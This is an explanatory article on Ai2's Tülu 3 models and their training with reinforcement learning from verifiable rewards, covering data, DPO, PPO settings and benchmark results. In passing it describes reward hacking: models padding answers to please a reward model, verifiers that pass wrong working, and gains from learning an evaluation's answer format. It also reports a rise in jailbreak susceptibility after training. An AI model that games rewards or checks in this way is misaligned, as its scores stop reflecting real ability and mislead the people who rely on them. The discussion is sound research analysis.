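# Tülu 3 and Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards

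## The Tülu 3 release and the training that comes before RLVR

Tülu 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released in November 2024. Ai2 started from Llama 3.1, a set of pretrained models whose weights Meta had made public, and trained them further. It published the data, code and test suite along with the finished models. The last stage of training is Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer and gives a fixed reward if the answer passes. The term has since become standard across the industry. RLVR starts from a model that has already gone through the earlier stages, so its effects are hard to judge without knowing what those stages did.

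### Post-training as it stood in 2024

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, Ai2's senior director of language research, told Tech Brew (2024) that a model fresh from pretraining is not designed for complex tasks like mathematical reasoning and cannot follow human instructions. Post-training is all the training that then turns the model into a usable assistant.

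The standard recipe came from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in March 2022. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them token by token. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use those judgements to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer in place of a human judge. In the usual method, if answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

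The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm in InstructGPT, and later in Tülu 3, was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the model. PPO uses a value model, a network that predicts future reward, to measure whether an answer did better than expected. Developers also subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the model drifts from the one that training started with. A weight called β sets the strength of the penalty.

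The penalty is there because a learned score is only an approximation. The reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, and it is most reliable on answers that resemble them. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores high, including answers that the reward model overrates. For example, if judges lean towards fuller answers, the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the language model then learns to pad. Nathan Lambert describes this side effect in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noting that answers from early RLHF systems grew longer for marginal gains in preference rankings.

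Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Over-optimization means training so hard on one reward that the quality it was meant to measure, or some other ability, gets worse. A KL penalty slows both but does not correct the score. Where answers can be checked, replacing the learned score with a check looks like a more direct remedy, although the checking program can have flaws too.

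### What Ai2 released, and why

By 2024 the large developers had moved well beyond a three-step process. Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 episode of Lambert's podcast. In each round Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers per prompt, kept the best, fine-tuned on them and then trained on preferences. Most companies disclosed much less than Meta. GeekWire called post-training a closely guarded secret that gave closed models an advantage. Ai2's team noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had released its post-training data. Outsiders could run many of those models because their weights were public, but they could not repeat the post-training that made the models useful.

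Open developers had fallen behind partly because they lacked training material. Hajishirzi told Tech Brew that the big companies had figured out post-training but the open-source community had not, because of the effort involved. Lambert, who was the first author of the Tülu 3 paper and worked at Ai2 at the time, gave an example in Latent Space's podcast interview *The RLVR Revolution* (2025). Academic groups had adopted one preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and a year later it was still the best open one available. He thought a better one had been possible, but nobody had done the work to make it.

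The November release included models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) added a 405B model on 30 January 2025. Ai2 published the training data, the evaluation code and the code for every training algorithm it considered, including those it rejected. It also released the intermediate models from the end of each stage, so outsiders can measure what each stage contributed.

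Some press coverage overstated the result. VentureBeat reported that Tülu 3 brought open models up to par with OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, but the only closed models the team reported beating were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small and cheap members of their families. Only the post-training was fully open, because Meta has never published the text it used to pretrain Llama 3.1. Ai2 addressed this a month later by applying the same recipe to OLMo 2, a model it had pretrained itself on public data.

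The recipe is short by industry standards, with a few clear stages that build on each other. Lambert said on Interconnects that a big reason was that the team wanted to beat Meta's complicated post-training but could not scale its organisation in the same way.

### Choosing the prompts

Ai2 counts prompt selection as a separate stage. The team first listed the skills it wanted the model to have: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, general chat and safety. It then gathered about 23 million prompts, mostly from public datasets, and looked for skills that they covered poorly.

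To fill those gaps, the team generated new prompts using personas, which are short descriptions of people. A language model asked a thousand times for a maths problem tends to return variations on a few themes. Adding a different persona to each request, such as a nurse who plans shift rotas or a geologist who studies landslides, makes the problems more varied because each has to suit a different person. The team used a public collection of about 250,000 personas to produce maths problems, coding tasks and instructions with precise constraints.

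Because Ai2 intended to redistribute all the data, the team also checked the licences of the datasets it drew on and left out subsets with problematic terms. A company that never publishes its data can postpone such licensing questions.

The team also removed benchmark questions from the training data, because a high score on a benchmark may reflect memory if the model has trained on its questions. It counted a test question as leaked when more than half of the question's tokens fell inside runs of eight tokens that it shared with a single training example. One public coding dataset overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The team dropped contaminated datasets where it could do so without harming the model, and otherwise removed the matching examples.

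The method catches copied test questions but misses paraphrased ones, because a question with new names and numbers shares few eight-token runs with the original. The team also tried matching by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, but found it hard to distinguish a reworded test question from a different problem on the same topic. The published data is therefore free of verbatim leaks but may still contain paraphrased test questions.

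As a second safeguard, the team divided its tests into development evaluations, which it consulted while designing the recipe, and unseen evaluations, which it held back until the models were finished. If developers pick the best of fifty data mixtures by their scores on a test, they fit the recipe to that test, even if none of its questions were in the training data. This kind of fitting can only be detected with tests that were held back.

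### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT stage trained the model to imitate answers to 939,344 prompts, about 4% of the pool. The team kept existing answers if they came from people or a leading model, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the rest. Much of what Tülu 3 learned at this stage therefore came from imitating GPT-4o, a closed model, which makes the open recipe somewhat less independent.

The team built the data mixture skill by skill. It first looked for data that gave strong results on one skill alone, then combined those sets and checked how much each one hurt performance on the other skills. Removing the safety data lowered the safety scores and left the other scores about the same. Removing the real conversations between users and chatbots lowered scores on more skills, most visibly general chat. Few developers publish such tests. They may be more useful than the final list of datasets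 to another group building its own model, because they indicate which datasets can be left out.

Supervised finetuning is limited because it uses only answers that someone judged good and gives every token in them equal weight, whether the token matters to the argument or is filler. Preference training adds direct comparisons between better and worse answers.

### Preference training with DPO

This stage required pairs of answers with one marked as better. The team collected answers to each prompt from several models, including its own SFT model, and had GPT-4o rate every answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well it followed the instructions. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one and was paired with a lower-rated answer. The final sets held 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. UltraFeedback, the dataset that open developers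 had relied on, covers roughly 64,000 prompts.

Lambert singled out two lessons in his release-day post, *Tülu 3*. Adding more preference prompts kept helping, up to about 30% of the size of the SFT set. It also helped to include answers written by the model being trained, a practice he attributed to closed labs. The second finding makes sense because training on comparisons between answers the model would never write does little to improve the answers it is likely to write.

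No human rated these pairs, and it is unclear how much that matters. In the Latent Space interview, Lambert said people at the leading labs keep telling him they still use human preference data. He has no access to that data and cannot measure what it adds. He guessed that its main benefit might be that people enjoy using the model more, which academic benchmarks hardly measure.

The team chose Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the preference pairs, over training a reward model and running PPO against it. For each answer, DPO divides the answer's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that training started from. This ratio serves as the reward. Training widens the gap between the preferred answer's ratio and the rejected one's, and β again controls how strongly the model is tied to the starting model.

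Standard DPO adds up the change in log-probability over all the tokens of an answer, so a long answer can build up a large total from tiny changes. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in a 400-token answer by 0.02 and of every token in a 100-token answer by 0.05. The totals are 8 and 5, so the long answer appears to have gained more, even though the short one gained more per token. The length-normalized objective divides each total by the number of tokens and compares the results, here 0.02 and 0.05. When the preferred answer is the longer one, as it often is, the model can no longer satisfy the objective with a tiny increase on each of hundreds of tokens. The team compared several variants and kept this one because it scored best on the development evaluations.

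The team chose DPO over PPO for preference training because it used much less compute. The two methods got similar average scores, though the team did not tune PPO much. The DPO run took about 4 hours on one node (a server, here with eight graphics processors), while the PPO run took about 28 hours on two, or 14 times as many node-hours. PPO has to generate new answers throughout training and keep four networks running: the model itself, a frozen copy for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value model. DPO uses a fixed dataset and needs only the model and its frozen copy. The difference in compute mattered because the team planned to test dozens of data mixtures. PPO might have scored higher with more tuning, so the comparison does not show that DPO is as good as PPO at its best.

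The team also tried rejection sampling, a step in Meta's recipe in which the model writes several answers, a judge picks the best, and the model trains on the chosen answers. The team dropped it because the gains were too small for the computing it required.

Finbarr Timbers, a researcher who joined Ai2 after Tülu 3, said on Interconnects that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes around the time of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025 that put large-scale reinforcement learning at the centre of post-training. Ai2 still used DPO for OLMo 3, released in late 2025. By 2026 several leading open-weight developers were training separate specialist models for areas such as maths and code, then teaching a single general model to match them all. The first three stages of Tülu 3, unlike the fourth, are best read as a careful record of how good post-training worked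 in 2024.

### Where RLVR came from

Rewarding a model for correct answers is an old idea. Lambert calls it almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and he lists several earlier groups that had applied it to language models. STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" of 2022, had a model write out its reasoning and an answer, fine-tuned it on the attempts that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. TRICE, from 2023, also learned from known answers, but treated the reasoning as a hidden variable and used statistical sampling to find reasoning that led to the right answer. VinePPO, from 2024, was the closest to RLVR. It used a variant of PPO with a reward of one or zero on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Other researchers ran the code that a model wrote and used the outcome as the training signal, and one group did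 something similar with a proof checker and named it reinforcement learning from verifier feedback.

The push to add such a stage to Tülu 3 came from a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead inventor of PPO. Lambert told Latent Space that he had been talking to Schulman about how the big labs do post-training, and that Schulman confirmed much of what he had supposed and added that everyone "just does RL on outputs". If Lambert's recollection of this private conversation is accurate, the closed labs were already doing something similar, and the Ai2 team was reconstructing a practice it had heard about. The release dates also support this, since OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, two months before Tülu 3 came out.

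Lambert makes only a modest claim to novelty. His release-day post described RLVR as a new style of training for the general post-training recipe, but also as very related to VinePPO and Quiet-STaR, a successor to STaR. In his textbook, he argues that the earlier systems either did not scale or improved at maths or code but lost general ability. Tülu 3 used a plain PPO trainer, rewarded correct answers, and tried to maintain the model's performance across a broad set of tests. It also extended the method beyond maths to instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a skill tested by IFEval. The new part was therefore the method's place in a general recipe, along with the published data and code. Lambert is describing his own team's work, but his account is easy to believe because he credits his predecessors with so much.

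The textbook gives the first candidate for RLVR's name as "RL with Ground Truth rewards", while Lambert recalled it in the interview as "RL from Ground Truths". He gives the same reason for the change in both. A maths problem has a single true answer to compare against, but many different programs can solve a coding task, and many different replies can satisfy a request for under 100 words. In all three cases, a program called a verifier can check whether an answer passes. "Verifiable" therefore covers every domain that has a verifier, including code, which the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 did not train on. The team also wanted a four-letter abbreviation to go with RLHF. Lambert credits Costa Huang and Hamish Ivison with leading most of the technical work. He says he knew the name had settled when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, began to use it after the release of DeepSeek R1.

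## How the RLVR stage works, step by step

The RLVR stage takes the DPO model and trains it further with PPO. The paper *Tülu 3* states the goal in one line. For prompts x and answers y that the model samples, training maximizes the average of

v(x, y) − β·KL

where v(x, y) is 10 if the verifier passes the answer and 0 if it does not. KL measures how far the model has drifted from the DPO model on that answer. For each token, the training code takes the log of its probability under the current model and subtracts the log of its probability under the DPO model. Ai2's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the documentation for that code, defines the KL term as the sum over all the tokens of the answer. If the tokens of a 200-token answer have become about 10% more probable on average, the KL is about 20.

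The 8B run used a β of 0.05, so a KL of 20 subtracts 1 point. A correct answer then scores 9 and a wrong one −1. The KL would have to reach 200 to cancel the 10-point reward for a correct answer. The penalty adds up over tokens, so a long answer loses more points than a short one with the same drift per token.

The choice of 10 matters only relative to β. A reward of 10 with a β of 0.05 has the same optimum as a reward of 1 with a β of 0.005. *DéjàQ* (2026), a later paper on evolving new training problems, uses the same objective with a reward of 0 or 1. A β from a paper using that scale must be multiplied by 10 to compare it with Tülu 3's.

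### The prompts and their verifiers

The team trained on 29,946 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with a checkable constraint. In his textbook, Lambert puts the number at about 10,000, but the paper lists the datasets one by one.

| Source | Prompts | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,473 | Whether the last number in the answer matches the key |
| MATH | 7,500 | Whether an answer extracted from the text matches the key |
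| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | Whether the answer satisfies the constraint |

The GSM8K verifier is the simplest. It compares the last number in the model's response with the correct answer. Suppose the question is how much money a baker has left after selling 12 loaves at $3 each and spending $9 on flour. The correct answer is 27. A response that ends with "the baker has 27 dollars left" passes, but one that ends with "27 dollars left from 12 loaves" fails because its last number is 12. The verifier doesn't check the working, so a response with a muddled calculation also passes if its last number is 27.

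Checking MATH answers takes more care because they include fractions, intervals and algebraic expressions, and models present them in different ways. The team used the same "flex" extraction as in its MATH evaluation, which looks for the final answer in more than one format. A verifier that accepted only one format would have rewarded the model partly for learning that format. One common format is a LaTeX box around the result. In the textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert explains that the box lets a simple pattern search find the answer however the model arrived at it.

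For the third set, the team took ordinary instructions and added constraints of the kinds that IFEval tests, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Each type of constraint has its own function that checks only that constraint, so a poor reply of the right length earns the full 10 points. Ai2 has since rewritten these functions. Its *Tulu3 Reproduction* page, which lists the commands used to produce each model, says to use the old version to repeat the original results and recommends the new functions and data for better ones.

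### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of prompts (224 in the 8B run). The model generates one answer to each prompt at a temperature of 1, which means it samples each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. The answers need to vary because the model can only learn from a better answer if it sometimes generates one.

The verifier then scores the answers. An answer that reaches the limit of 2,048 tokens without a token that marks its end scores −10. Without this penalty, it would score no lower than a wrong answer that ended within the limit. The training code then subtracts the KL penalty from the score.

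The code now has one score per answer, but PPO has to adjust the probability of every token, so it needs an advantage for each one. The advantage estimates how much better the answer went from that token onward than expected. The value model predicts the expected reward at every token. If the value model predicts a reward of 6 after the model has restated the baker's problem and 8 after the model has correctly written 12 × 3 = 36, the tokens in between get credit for the increase.

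More exactly, let r be the reward that arrives at a token, which is only the KL penalty except at the last token, where the verifier's score comes in. Let V be the value model's prediction. The surprise at token t is

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

and the advantage of token t is δ(t) + 0.95·δ(t+1) + 0.95²·δ(t+2) and so on to the end of the answer. The method is called generalized advantage estimation, and 0.95 is the setting that Ai2 lists for all three model sizes. A surprise 20 tokens later counts for 36% of its size, and one 100 tokens later for less than 1%. In a long answer, then, the early tokens hardly feel the verifier's score directly. They learn about it through the value model's predictions, so a poor value model gives them poor guidance.

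Next, the code normalizes the advantages by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If we ignore the KL penalty and the value estimates, a batch in which 80% of the answers are right has a mean score of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. A right answer gets (10 − 8)/4 = +0.5 and a wrong one gets (0 − 8)/4 = −2. If only 20% are right, a right answer gets +2 and a wrong one gets −0.5. The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight, so the model learns mostly from its occasional successes early in training on hard problems, and mostly from its remaining failures later. In this simplified case, the model would learn nothing from a batch in which every answer scored the same.

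Finally, PPO updates the model, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with a negative one. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable than when the model generated it, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. The same limit applies to a token with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less probable. The 8B run made four passes over each batch before discarding the answers and sampling new ones. The team also switched off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, because the random changes would distort the comparison between old and new probabilities.

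The 20% limit restrains how much the model changes on a single batch, but hundreds of small changes could still add up to a large one. The KL penalty discourages this because it grows with the model's total distance from the DPO model.

### Where the value model and the language model start

Ai2 compared different starting weights for the value model on GSM8K, and those of a general reward model worked best. Ai2 had trained this reward model from the 8B SFT model, using the preference pairs from the DPO stage. NVIDIA also recommends starting from a reward model in the documentation for its own PPO code, because it gives useful feedback early in training. A reward model can already roughly estimate how good an answer is, but it gives one score for the whole answer, so training has to turn it into a network that predicts the reward at every token.

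The reward in RLVR comes only from the verifier. The released commands load the 8B reward model but multiply its score by 0.0. The value model still starts from the reward model's weights, so anyone who wants to repeat the recipe must first collect preference data and train a reward model. Lambert's release-day post, *Tülu 3*, described RLVR as reinforcement learning "without a reward model", which is accurate for the reward but not for the whole recipe. Biases the value model inherits from the reward model can affect which tokens get the credit, at least until training has fitted the value model to the verifier's scores, but they cannot make a wrong answer pass.

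The team also ran RLVR from both the DPO model and the weaker SFT model. Both reached the same reward on the training prompts, but the SFT model needed a larger KL divergence from its starting point to get there and usually ended with worse test scores. Training reward did not show this benefit of the preference stage, so it is a poor guide for choosing between runs.

### Repeated prompts, β and the choice of checkpoint

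RLVR can reuse its prompts many times. The GSM8K ablations ran for about 100,000 episodes (one prompt with one answer each), or about 13 passes over the 7,473 questions. The code reshuffles the prompts after each pass. SFT usually stops after one or two passes because the model starts to memorize the example answers. In RLVR the model writes a new answer each time and never sees the reference answer, so repetition does less harm. Lambert writes that later RLVR runs can make hundreds or thousands of passes over a few data points.

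The team tried several values of the KL penalty coefficient β in the ablations and again for the final models. They had to find the right value by running the training and testing the results, because the objective does not include the abilities that the penalty is meant to protect.

Tülu 3 chose the final checkpoints (copies of the model saved during a run) by their scores on the development evaluations. The released commands save a checkpoint every 100 steps for the 8B model, every 40 for the 70B and every 25 for the 405B. Choosing checkpoints and β by these scores fits the models slightly to the development evaluations, as choosing data mixtures did.

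The table gives the main settings and the cost of the final runs.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | All three sets | All three sets | MATH only |
| β | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Answers per batch | 224 | 640 | 1,856 |
| GPUs | 8 | 48 | 256 |
| Hours | 65 | 60 | 46 |
| GPU-hours | 520 | 2,880 | 11,776 |

The latest version of the paper gives two values of β for the 70B model, 0.07 in the list of settings and 0.7 in the account of the final runs. The 0.7 is almost certainly a misprint. The released command and the model's page, Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B*, both give 0.07. The larger value also looks implausible, because a KL of 20 would then subtract 14 points and reduce the reward for a correct answer from 10 to −4.

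Ai2's documents also give different settings for the 405B run. The model's page, Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*, lists a maximum answer length of 2,048 tokens and four passes over each batch, while the paper lists 1,024 tokens and one pass. The released command uses the paper's answer length and the model page's four passes. Ai2 describes the released commands as almost exactly those it ran, so they are the best guide for repeating the work.

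### Generating and training at the same time

The 8B run took 520 GPU-hours, about 16 times as many as the DPO run, largely because PPO has to keep generating answers. Generation and training run best on different software, so Ai2 put them on separate GPUs. In the 8B run, one GPU generated answers with vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, and the other seven trained the model.

Ai2 runs generation and training at the same time because the GPUs assigned to each would otherwise sit idle while the others worked. While the training GPUs update the model on one batch, the generating GPU produces the next batch with the weights it already has. In a toy program from Ai2's documentation, each of seven rounds needs one second of generation and one second of training. Running the two steps in turn takes 14 seconds, while overlapping them takes 8.

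The drawback is that the model learns from answers that a slightly older version of itself wrote. PPO can tolerate some of this mismatch because it already compares each token's current probability with its probability when the answer was generated. The mismatch grows if generation falls several steps behind training. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning calls asynchronous training crucial to modern reinforcement learning for language models, and adds that developers have to correct for the mismatch.

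The 70B run used 40 GPUs for training and was meant to use another eight for generation, but that configuration crashed for reasons the team did not understand. The team used four for generation instead, which apparently left four of the 48 GPUs idle.

### The 405B run

At 405B, the model's size became the main obstacle. According to Ai2, a single copy for generation took 16 GPUs, which left 240 of the 256 for training. Each step took about 550 seconds to generate answers, 25 to send the new weights to the generating GPUs and 1,500 to train. If these stages ran one after another, the final model's 75 steps would have taken about 43 hours, close to the reported 46. If generation had fully overlapped with training, they would have taken about 32 hours, so the run probably got little benefit from the asynchronous design.

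The team paired the 405B model with an 8B value model to save compute. Ai2 presents this as a compromise required by the model's size, but the 70B run seems to have used an 8B value model too, because its command also points to the 8B reward model and Ai2 lists no larger one. A small value model has to predict whether a much more capable model will solve a problem, sometimes one the small model could not solve itself. Ai2 suggested future work on larger value models and on methods that don't need a value model.

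The team also dropped GSM8K and the constrained instructions after finding that MATH alone gave better results at this size. Smaller models had done better with the mixture. Ai2 hypothesizes that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialized data. A simpler explanation for GSM8K may be that the 405B DPO model had little left to learn from most of its prompts, since it already answered 94.2% of the GSM8K test questions correctly, against 59.9% for MATH. That explanation fits the constrained instructions less well, because the same model scored 85.0% on IFEval.

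Ai2 tuned few settings at the 405B size because each trial took so much computing. The final model is the last checkpoint the team saved before its computing time ran out. Performance on MATH had not levelled off by then, so the results do not show the most RLVR could have done for this model.

### What later recipes changed

The value model was the first component to be dropped. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected score. If 12 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Dropping the value model saves memory and removes the need for a reward model to initialize it. However, basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it cannot give extra credit to the line that made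 the solution work. Prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong also provide no training signal, which is one reason later recipes filter prompts by difficulty.

Ai2 itself switched to GRPO within three months. In February 2025 it released Tülu 3.1 8B, which starts from the same DPO model and uses the same prompts, but trains with GRPO and 16 answers per prompt. Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* reports that it beat the original 8B model on almost all of Ai2's evaluations. This shows that the original recipe could be improved, but not how much of the gain came from GRPO, because Ai2 also lowered β from 0.05 to 0.01, raised the learning rate and removed the −10 penalty for unfinished answers.

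The order of the stages has also changed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA's guide to a 2026 model, describes starting RLVR with GRPO directly from the SFT model. Tülu 3's ablation would count against that choice, but NVIDIA's recipe also includes RLHF and training from specialized teacher models, so RLVR does not have to build on earlier preference training.

The largest change is in scale. According to Lambert, the final reinforcement learning run for Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs. That run used more than ten times the GPU-hours of the Tülu 3 405B run, though the model is less than a tenth of the size.

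Developers have also extended the method to tasks that no simple program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes "semi-verifiable" rewards, where each prompt comes with a list of criteria and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and the reward is based on the weighted sum. A medical answer could gain points for recommending a necessary test and lose them for suggesting a dangerous dose. The judge can be wrong about any criterion, and its errors directly affect the reward.

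## What the RLVR stage added to the models

Ai2's headline results compare the finished models with their rivals, so they reflect the combined effect of every training stage. RLVR's contribution is the final model's scores minus the DPO model's scores.

### The gain at each size

Each cell below gives the score after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, from the main results in *Tülu 3*. The average covers twelve development tests for the two smaller models and ten for the 405B model, so it is not comparable across all three sizes.

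| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

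At 8B, the average rose by 4.5 points between SFT and the final model. DPO added 4.1 of those points and RLVR added 0.4. In the RLVR stage, scores on the three tests that match its training prompts rose by a combined 6.3 points, while the other nine lost a combined 1.5. GSM8K improved most, by 3.3 points, which removed about a fifth of the DPO model's remaining errors. The 1.3-point gain on IFEval is much less certain because it amounts to about seven of the test's 541 prompts. Some other 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but they tended to do worse on other tests, and the team did not release them as the final model.

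At 70B, RLVR changed almost nothing. The team explains the GSM8K result by noting that the DPO model already had little room to improve. The KL divergence also stayed well below 1 throughout the run, so the model hardly moved from its starting point. The team attributed this to the low learning rate, but a higher one had made the KL rise sharply early in training and lowered the average score. The flat result is therefore weak evidence of what RLVR could do at this size.

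The 405B model had the largest gain, 7.4 points on MATH. However, DPO had just lowered its MATH score by 3.5 points, so the final model is only 3.9 points above the SFT model. Ai2 reported that RLVR improved MATH more at this scale than at the smaller ones and compared this with the findings on DeepSeek-R1. The three runs are weak evidence for a claim about scale, because the 405B model trained on MATH alone while the smaller models trained on all three sets of prompts. DPO had also already raised the smaller models' MATH scores by 8.6 and 10.5 points.

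### The fall in the safety score

The safety score averages six benchmarks. Most of them test whether the model refuses harmful requests, and two also test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. The 8B model's score fell by 5.9 points in the DPO stage and by another 1.7 in the RLVR stage.

Most of the second fall comes from a single benchmark, Do-Anything-Now, which wraps harmful requests in "jailbreak" prompts designed to keep a model from refusing. The 8B model's score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. Scores on the two other jailbreak benchmarks fell by about 2 points each during RLVR. The score on HarmBench, where most harmful requests are direct, rose slightly, from 94.4 to 94.7. RLVR thus made the 8B model somewhat easier to jailbreak, but not noticeably more willing to answer a direct harmful request.

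The safety score also fell slightly at 70B, but it rose by 1.2 points at 405B. The 405B run left out the constrained instructions, on which the model earns rewards for obeying and never for refusing. That could explain the difference, but the runs differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### The comparisons with other models

Tülu 3 8B, the smallest Tülu 3 model, averages 65.1 on the development tests, behind the 66.5 of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. This contradicts the paper's claim that Tülu 3 beats all other open-weight models of its size on these tests. Qwen's lead is much larger on MATH, where it scores 69.9 to Tülu's 43.7. Tülu 3 8B does beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model, which averages 62.9.

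At 70B, Tülu 3 averages 76.2 to Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct's 72.8, but nearly all of that lead comes from DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark on which Tülu 3 scored 74.3 and Qwen scored 34.2. Without DROP, Tülu 3 averages 76.4 and Qwen averages 76.3. The team notes that many of the lowest scores in its tables come from models that failed to follow the required answer format or repeated themselves. Tülu 3's lead over Claude 3.5 Haiku, which averaged 75.3, is also uncertain, because the team estimated Haiku's score on one test statistically and took another from Anthropic's documentation.

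Ai2 described the 405B model as competitive with or superior to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Its average score was 80.7, below GPT-4o's 81.6. The paper gives DeepSeek V3 an average of 75.9, but the ten scores it lists for that model average 78.3. Using 78.3 reduces Tülu 3's lead from 4.8 points to 2.4, more than half of which comes from the safety score.

The DPO models already beat or trailed the same rivals on average score as the final models did, so RLVR did not change the outcome of any of these comparisons. The headline results therefore mainly reflect the data, SFT and DPO.

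Tülu 3 compares less favourably with Llama 3.1 Instruct on the unseen evaluations. Llama averaged 36.4 against 34.2 at 8B and 51.3 against 47.2 at 70B, and it led on six of the seven tests at both sizes. The reversal is largest in mathematics, where Tülu 3 70B beat Llama by 63.0 to 56.4 on MATH but lost by 62.4 to 49.8 on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of problems the team had held back. Part of this gap arose because the Tülu models had learned to write in LaTeX, the notation that MATH uses. They used it even when it wasn't needed, which disrupted their reasoning and the program that extracted their answers. The unseen suite also has no safety test, where Tülu 3 has a large lead, and Meta may have used some of the other tests while developing its own models, which could have raised Llama's scores.

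### How far the gains can be trusted

RLVR trained the models under conditions very close to those of the tests. The training questions came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and each GSM8K question followed the same eight worked examples used in the test. The MATH verifier and the MATH evaluation also shared rules for extracting answers. The team found that these rules could raise a reported MATH score by up to 10 points compared with requiring a strict answer format. A model can therefore gain some points by learning to answer a particular prompt in a format that the evaluation program can read.

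The choice of checkpoint adds another bias. For the 8B model, the team kept the checkpoint with the best results on MATH and IFEval, two of the three tests on which the paper reports a gain. Scores vary by chance from one checkpoint to the next, so the highest scores are partly luck. The GSM8K gain is less exposed to this bias, which is another reason to trust it more.

Held-out mathematics gives some evidence that the 8B model really improved. Its score on DeepMind Mathematics rose from 33.0 to 35.4 in the RLVR stage. DPO had added 10.5 points on MATH but only 0.7 on DeepMind Mathematics, so RLVR's gain on MATH was much smaller than DPO's but carried over better to the held-out test. The 2.4-point rise is weak evidence, though, because scores on two tests that RLVR did not target moved by more than that in the same stage. The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose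 by 4.5 points, and the score on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, fell by 2.5.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. Lambert and Hajishirzi, who had worked on Tülu 3, were among the co-authors. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics and popular with RLVR researchers, and tested it on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems.

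| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Lambert's early Interconnects account, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, reported 24.6 points for correct rewards and 15.8 for random ones. Those figures still circulate, but the current version of the paper, which Shao and colleagues revised in February 2026, reports 29.1 and 21.4.

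The paper attributes Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain in accuracy largely to the model writing Python code more often. Before the training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were right about twice as often as the others. Training with random rewards raised the share to over 90%.

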